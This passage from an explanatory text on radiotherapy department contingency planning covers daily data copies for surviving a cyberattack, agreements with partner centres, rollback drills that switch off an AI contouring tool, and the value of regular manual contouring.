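The daily copy should include the list of patients on treatment, their contact details, the fractions they have had, and their plans and contours in a format that another system can load. Marburg's archived PDFs were readable, but a planning system cannot calculate with a PDF. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A practical cyberattack contingency plan for radiation oncology*, describe software that saves the essential data automatically, so that staff can build a second information system from it. They expect it to add little work for clinics, though they are judging their own software. An ordinary backup of the whole system is not enough, because *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through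 the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* (2025) warns that it can itself be infected, or that security staff may quarantine it.

An agreement with another centre costs little until someone uses it. Ireland could act quickly in part because it already had a contract with private hospitals from the COVID-19 pandemic. Vorwerk and colleagues recommend sending test plans between the centres in advance and keeping letter templates outside the information system. For failures of an AI tool, a partner that uses a different product is preferable, because a centre with the same version may have to withdraw it on the same day.

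A drill shows whether the rollback plan works and how long it takes. Staff could switch off the tool and plan three recent patients by hand, from the scan to an approved plan, while someone times each step. This gives the department measured times for the capacity calculation and reveals expired licences and missing templates. The drill should also include restoring a backup, which Vorwerk and colleagues say most clinics rarely test. The Marburg team could have learned from such a test how long a restoration takes before they needed one.

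The value of regular manual cases is harder to judge. If six people each contour one patient a month from scratch and take 90 minutes, the work takes nine hours a month. But the Polish doctors did about 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, unaided practice alone did not prevent it. Feedback from a colleague would probably make the cases more useful. The department can also use these contours to monitor the tool, which makes the time easier to justify.

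A local copy of a cloud-based tool helps if the internet connection or the supplier's servers fail, but not if the tool's contours are wrong, since the copy produces the same errors. A cyberattack may also disable the copy if it runs on the same network as the hospital's other systems.
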